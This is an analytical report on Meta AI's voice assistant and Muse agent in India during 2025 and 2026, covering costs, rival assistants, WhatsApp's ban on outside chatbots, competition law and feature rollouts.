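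Sensor Tower (2026) estimates that Indians spent 1.23 trillion hours on phone apps in 2025, or more than 840 hours for every person in the country. But advertisers pay less to reach people who have less to spend. Li told investors in April 2026 that growth in "lower monetizing regions" had held back Meta's average price per advertisement, although the average rose 12%.

Low revenue matters more for an assistant than for a social network because every answer uses computing power. Outside developers pay $3 per 1,000 minutes for Muse Voice Transcribe. At that price, transcribing ten minutes of speech a day would cost about $2.73 a quarter. That is about half of what Meta earned from an Asia-Pacific user in late 2023, but only 4% of what it earned from a North American one.

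Meta's own costs are presumably well below the price it charges others, and its revenue per user has risen since 2023. But transcription is only part of what a spoken answer costs. A popular voice feature in India could therefore lose money for years, unless it led people to see more ads or buy more through Meta's apps.

Meta hopes to earn more from businesses that use WhatsApp. Non-advertising revenue from its family of apps reached $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 73% in a year, mainly from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. Advertising brought in $59.4 billion. On the call reporting these results, Zuckerberg introduced WhatsApp's new head, Kunal Shah, as the builder of one of India's most important payment companies. His appointment suggests Meta still thinks it can make money from Indian commerce, despite its poor record in payments.

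### Rival assistants

India is Meta AI's largest market, but Meta AI may not be the most popular assistant there. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that more than 100 million people in India were using ChatGPT every week. Its monthly total was probably higher, since a monthly count includes people who use it less than once a week. If the rough estimate of 140 million monthly users for Meta AI is close, the two could be about equally popular. OpenAI did not say how many of its users talk to ChatGPT instead of typing.

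Google was well ahead of Meta in Indian languages. It announced Gemini Live in Hindi and eight other Indian languages, including Bengali, 19 months before Meta launched voice in its app. In late 2025 it also brought Search Live to India in English and Hindi. Search Live lets people ask Google Search questions aloud and show it things through the phone's camera. Meta's Live AI would offer something similar when it reached the app in India.

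Sarvam, whose tools Meta had used for Hindi on its glasses, also became a competitor in February 2026, when it released Indus, a chat app that people can talk to. Sarvam specialises in Indian languages, but it had to build an audience from scratch, while Meta and Google could advertise their assistants inside apps that most Indian smartphone owners already used.

Several companies were also giving away AI subscriptions. In July 2025 Airtel, one of India's largest mobile networks, began offering its customers a free year of the paid plan from Perplexity, an AI search service. Its rival Jio followed in October with 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan. From November OpenAI gave Indians who signed up a free year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost 399 rupees a month.

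These offers make it hard to charge for an assistant in India, and they weaken one of Meta's advantages, its free assistant. They also make user numbers harder to interpret, because people on free plans may leave when they have to pay.

Meta also gave up some of its advantage over these rivals by launching voice outside WhatsApp. Indians who had to install an app to talk to an assistant could have installed ChatGPT just as easily. Gemini comes preinstalled on many Android phones, and the great majority of Indian smartphone owners use Android.

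### WhatsApp's bar on other chatbots

Until January 2026, Indians could also use chatbots from some of Meta's rivals inside WhatsApp, by messaging them like any other contact. OpenAI said more than 50 million people worldwide had used ChatGPT this way. The companies connected their chatbots through the WhatsApp Business Platform, which Meta provides so that shops, banks and airlines can message customers.

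Meta ended this with a rule that it published on 18 October 2025 and enforced from 15 January 2026. According to Storyboard18's *Meta bans third-party AI chatbots like ChatGPT and Perplexity from WhatsApp* (2025), the rule covers general assistants but not businesses that use AI for customer service. An airline's chatbot can still answer questions about a delayed flight, even if it runs on OpenAI's model.

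Meta argued that it had built the platform for businesses to serve their customers, and that general chatbots strained systems not designed for them. It added that people could still get other assistants from app stores and websites, which is true, as ChatGPT's numbers in India show. The strain is plausible, since a chatbot may send far more messages than a shop, but Meta could have dealt with that by charging for the messages.

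Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) says that general assistants may operate only in listed countries where the law requires Meta to admit them. By October the list consisted of Brazil, where Meta charges for each message, and Italy, most of the rest of Europe and Türkiye, where it doesn't. India is not on the list. Since 1 October Meta has also charged all businesses for this kind of message, which makes it harder to justify the ban as protection against heavy users who pay nothing.

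Regulators elsewhere forced those exceptions. On 24 December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, warning that the ban would affect competition irreversibly, according to the law firm TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law*. The European Union went further in June 2026 and gave Meta five working days to let rival chatbots onto WhatsApp free of charge while the EU investigated, Geo News' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports.

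India's Competition Commission does not appear to have opened an inquiry into the bar. Its October 2025 study of AI markets listed bundling and self-preferencing (favouring one's own products) among the risks, and recommended that companies regulate themselves. *India*, a review by the law firm AZB & Partners, describes the commission's attitude to AI as "wait-and-see", with no enforcement so far.

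A complaint could build on a late 2025 ruling by the tribunal that hears appeals against the commission, which agreed that WhatsApp is dominant in smartphone messaging in India. The tribunal upheld Meta's fine over WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy, finding that WhatsApp's data sharing had made it harder for Meta's rivals to compete in online display advertising.

But the same ruling would weaken the most obvious argument against the bar, that Meta uses its power in messaging to win users for its assistant. The tribunal rejected a similar claim about advertising because Indian law requires the "same enterprise" to operate in both markets, and it treated WhatsApp and Meta as separate companies, even though Meta owns WhatsApp. Meta could presumably make the same defence for Meta AI. A rival might do better to argue that WhatsApp had directly denied it access to customers.

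The tribunal's ruling may not be final, because Meta and WhatsApp have appealed to India's Supreme Court. Fox Mandal's *WhatsApp to comply with data sharing directions* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in February 2026 to follow the tribunal's directions on data sharing, but that the main appeals were still pending that month. The government has also drafted a Digital Competition Bill that would set rules in advance for the largest platforms, and a ministry report in August 2025 suggested extending it to virtual assistants.

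Meta's treatment of customer-service bots could become a second source of complaints. *WhatsApp is launching a new pricing structure later this year* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that WhatsApp's new fees raise overall costs for companies running such bots on ChatGPT, Claude and other outside models. Meta sells a competing product, Business Agent, which an Indian retailer may find cheaper even if it is free to use another company's model.

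## What followed in India, June to December 2026

Of the upgrades Meta promised in May, only Muse Spark in WhatsApp and Meta's other chat apps had probably reached India by early December. It is unclear whether Live AI and shopping mode had arrived in the Indian app. Owners of Meta's glasses could hear live cricket scores, and Indians could pay for extra features in Instagram and WhatsApp. Muse, the agent that Meta launched in North America in September, was not yet available in India.

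### The May promises

In May, The Bridge Chronicle expected Live AI and the shopping tools to arrive "later this year". There is no firm evidence on whether they arrived by the end of December. Indian users could check the app for both, but checking one phone wouldn't show whether the whole country had them, because Meta often releases features to some users before others.

The evidence on WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger is better but indirect. In April Meta's chief financial officer told investors that Muse Spark powered direct chats across the company's apps, and on 12 May Meta wrote that it was now bringing the model "everywhere". In July Zuckerberg compared the assistant's daily use with the period before the rebuild, as if the rebuild was complete. None of these statements mentions India, but India is the assistant's largest market, and it would have been odd to talk about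 the rebuild this way if most Indians were still getting answers from Llama.

Muse Spark had not reached glasses in India by late June. On 23 June 2026 Meta introduced Meta Glasses, a new line starting at $299 that included Muse Spark at launch. In the announcement, Meta said the model was also running on Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses, but only in the United States and Canada. India was not among the 17 countries where Meta said it was selling the new line. Tech Observer (2026) noted that Meta had not announced Indian availability.

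On 10 November, the Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* reported that Meta had promised Muse for its Ray-Ban glasses in India "in the coming months". The article is about the Muse agent, but Meta may have meant Muse Spark, since the names are so similar. If so, Indian glasses still lacked that model in November. If Meta meant the agent, we can't tell from the promise which model the glasses were using.

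In June, Meta announced that live translation on its glasses would gain 14 languages, including Hindi, for a total of 20. When the Ray-Ban glasses went on sale in India in 2025, they could translate only between four European languages. Hindi is the only Indian language on the new list, so a Hindi speaker still couldn't use the feature to talk with a Tamil or Bengali speaker. Meta gives the list for Meta Glasses, which it doesn't sell in India, and it is unclear whether Indian owners of the older glasses also got Hindi translation.

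In May, Meta had not promised to add more Indian languages to voice conversations, and it is unclear whether it later did. A Tamil speaker with a Mac could probably use Muse Voice Transcribe to dictate a question to the assistant, but this is more limited than having a conversation with it.

| Feature | In India by early December 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI in the phone app | Unclear | May: The Bridge Chronicle expected it later in the year |
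| Shopping mode with Marketplace | Unclear | May: the same report |
| Muse Spark in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger | Probably available | April to July: Meta's statements about its apps worldwide |
| Muse Spark on glasses | Not in June; unclear since | June: Meta named only the United States and Canada |
| Voice conversations in more Indian languages | Unclear | May: English, Hindi and Bengali |

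### Cricket on the glasses

With Live Cricket Updates, owners of Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses can follow a team and hear scores, wickets, milestones and the result. MySmartPrice's *Meta Brings Live Cricket Updates to Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta Glasses* adds that the wearer can name an upcoming match instead of a team, which would help when a team name is ambiguous, for instance if India's men and women are both playing that day.

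The feature is hard to date. Meta describes it in a passage at the top of an October 2025 post, but probably added that passage later, because it sits above the original announcement and mentions Oakley glasses, which the rest of the post does not. October 2025 is therefore only the earliest possible date, and the updates may have arrived well before June 2026.

In an ordinary voice conversation, the user asks for the score and the assistant looks it up. Here the glasses announce updates without being asked each time, which suits someone in a meeting who wouldn't know when a wicket had fallen. Some part of the system therefore has to keep following the match for hours after a single request. Meta does not explain where the scores come from. A direct feed of match data would be the obvious choice, since a web search might return an old scorecard.

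Meta also hadn't specified which forms of cricket the feature covers, according to MySmartPrice. A wearer who welcomes an update every few minutes during a Twenty20 match, which is over in an evening, may find the same frequency unbearable during a Test match, which can last five days.

The updates were available only in English. This is surprising because the same glasses have handled Hindi since October 2025. Wicket alerts are also short and predictable, so they should be much easier to produce in Hindi than answers to open questions. MySmartPrice reports that Meta had not disclosed any plans for other languages.

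Before cricket, Meta had already designed a payment feature for Indian owners of its glasses. Meta said in its original October post that they would soon be able to pay bills of less than 1,000 rupees by looking at a QR code and saying "Hey Meta, scan and pay", with the money coming from the bank account linked to their WhatsApp. So a good deal of Meta's work specifically for India went into a product that few Indians own, while the free phone app mostly got features designed for the whole world.

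### Business Agent and the paid plans

Business Agent, which Meta sells to companies to answer their customers on WhatsApp, probably reached India in July 2026. It is a different product from Meta AI, although customers may not notice. If a sari shop in Kolkata chooses to use Business Agent, the software replies on the shop's behalf when a customer messages to ask whether the shop is open on Sunday, whereas Meta AI answers people who have chosen to ask it something.

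Meta also began charging Indians for extras in its apps. Samaddar, in *Meta Is Now Charging for WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram*, lists WhatsApp Plus at 79 rupees a month, and Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus at $3.99, or about 400 rupees. The Free Press Journal's *Instagram Plus up for grabs in India at 299 per month* reports a lower Indian price for Instagram Plus, 299 rupees. Subscribers get more ways to customise their profile and more information about their audience, but Instagram itself remains free.

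Meta planned to combine these subscriptions under the name Meta One, along with a paid plan for the assistant called Meta AI Plus. Meta One probably launched in September, but its Indian price is unclear, and the 299-rupee price of Instagram Plus doesn't indicate what Meta AI Plus would cost. There is no sign that Indians had to pay for voice conversations.

The separate prices at least show what Meta thought Indians might pay. WhatsApp Plus and Instagram Plus together cost 378 rupees a month, almost as much as ChatGPT Go at its normal price. Someone with about 400 rupees a month to spend could pay for either a better chatbot or extra features for their Instagram profile.

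### The Muse agent

Muse and Meta AI both run on Muse Spark, but Muse does more with the model. If someone wants to fly from Kolkata to Delhi on Friday, Meta AI can search for flights and describe them, while Muse is meant to draw up a plan, find a suitable flight and book it once the user has authorised the booking.

An agent that can spend money or send email needs stricter controls than a chatbot. According to Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026), Muse works inside a private virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates its work. A second agent, Sentinel, helps check that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval.

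Meta released Muse country by country:

| Date in 2026 | Where Muse was available |
|---|---|
| 8 September | United States |
| 18 September | Canada |
| By 10 November | Japan and Singapore |
| By 24 November | United Kingdom |
| 7 December | European Union |

Manga's *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?* (2026) covers the British launch, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) covers the European one. Muse apparently also gained a voice in November, but this did not benefit users in India.

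Some Indians first came across Muse by accident. The icon that Kapoor noticed on Instagram in October was among the options for sharing a reel or post. Tapping it brought up a "Get app" button, which led to a message that the app was "not available in your country". Meta had presumably added the icon without hiding it in every country where Muse was unavailable.

By 10 November Meta was putting Indians who tried to sign up on a waiting list. The Free Press Journal, citing The Hindu, reported that some people had got in by using a VPN, which makes a phone appear to be in another country, and had kept their access after turning it off. They risked losing the Meta account they signed up with, because Meta's terms require users to be physically in a supported country.

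The Hindu had also spotted prices in rupees. Muse is free up to a limit, and two paid plans raise that limit:

| Plan | US price a month | Reported Indian price a month | Reported weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | $20 | 1,799 rupees | 500 million tokens |
| Max | $100 | 8,999 rupees | 3 billion tokens |

Both Indian prices are about 5% below a straight conversion from dollars. They look deliberately chosen, which suggests that Meta was preparing to launch in India. However, Meta had not confirmed the prices or given a launch date, and it does not appear to have launched Muse there by early December.

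The delay is more likely due to money than to language or law. Every place on the list of launches is much richer than India, and an agent working through a long task uses far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question. A free version in India could become very expensive for Meta if even a small share of WhatsApp's users took it up. Language and law don't explain the delay very well, because Muse reached Japan, where most people don't use English, and the European Union, whose privacy rules are stricter than India's and where Meta had held back other uses of AI.

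Subscriptions could change that calculation. At the reported price of 1,799 rupees a month, one Indian subscriber to the Power plan would bring in about $57 a quarter, ten times what Meta earned from an average user in Asia-Pacific in late 2023. If one user in fifty subscribed, Meta's revenue per user would rise by about a fifth, before app-store fees and the cost of running the agent. But the plan costs four and a half times the normal price of ChatGPT Go, so one in fifty may be optimistic.

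Muse could eventually matter more to Indians than anything Meta promised in May. The Free Press Journal mentions reports that WhatsApp may soon replace Meta AI with Muse. If Meta made the change in India, Meta AI would disappear from the app where most Indians use it. If Meta made it only in countries that already had Muse, Indians would keep an older product while Meta turned its attention elsewhere. Either way, Meta would seem to have little reason to put much more work into Meta AI's Hindi and Bengali.

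Muse's hardware hadn't reached India either. In September Meta presented the Muse Charm, a pocket device for using the agent, along with camera-free glasses and $1,299 virtual-reality glasses. Gupta (2026) reports in *Meta unveils $1,299 VR glasses, camera-free AI glasses and Muse Charm* that Meta had not announced an Indian launch.

### Which model answers Indian users

Indians who talk to Meta AI are almost certainly getting answers from a version of Muse Spark, but it is unclear which one. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Muse Spark still powered the assistant in the Meta AI app in July, when Meta released version 1.1. Version 1.3 was out by September.

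Voice conversations in India probably ran on a later version than April's, because keeping an old model running for one country would be extra work. Meta could still have kept a smaller or older version for quick replies, and it would have had the most reason to do so for spoken conversations. Asking the assistant doesn't help much, since language models are often wrong about their own version number.

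Muse Wonder, a more capable model from October, is a less likely candidate. Kanchwala reports in *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* that Meta was selling developers access to Wonder and had limited the fuller version to Muse Code subscribers. Meta designed both for agents, and there is no sign that it had put either into the free assistant in India.

Researchers can directly test the written Hindi and Bengali of Muse Spark Open, the open-weight version from October. If the app uses a similar version, their results would be a rough guide to how well the assistant composes answers in those languages, but not to how often it mishears questions.
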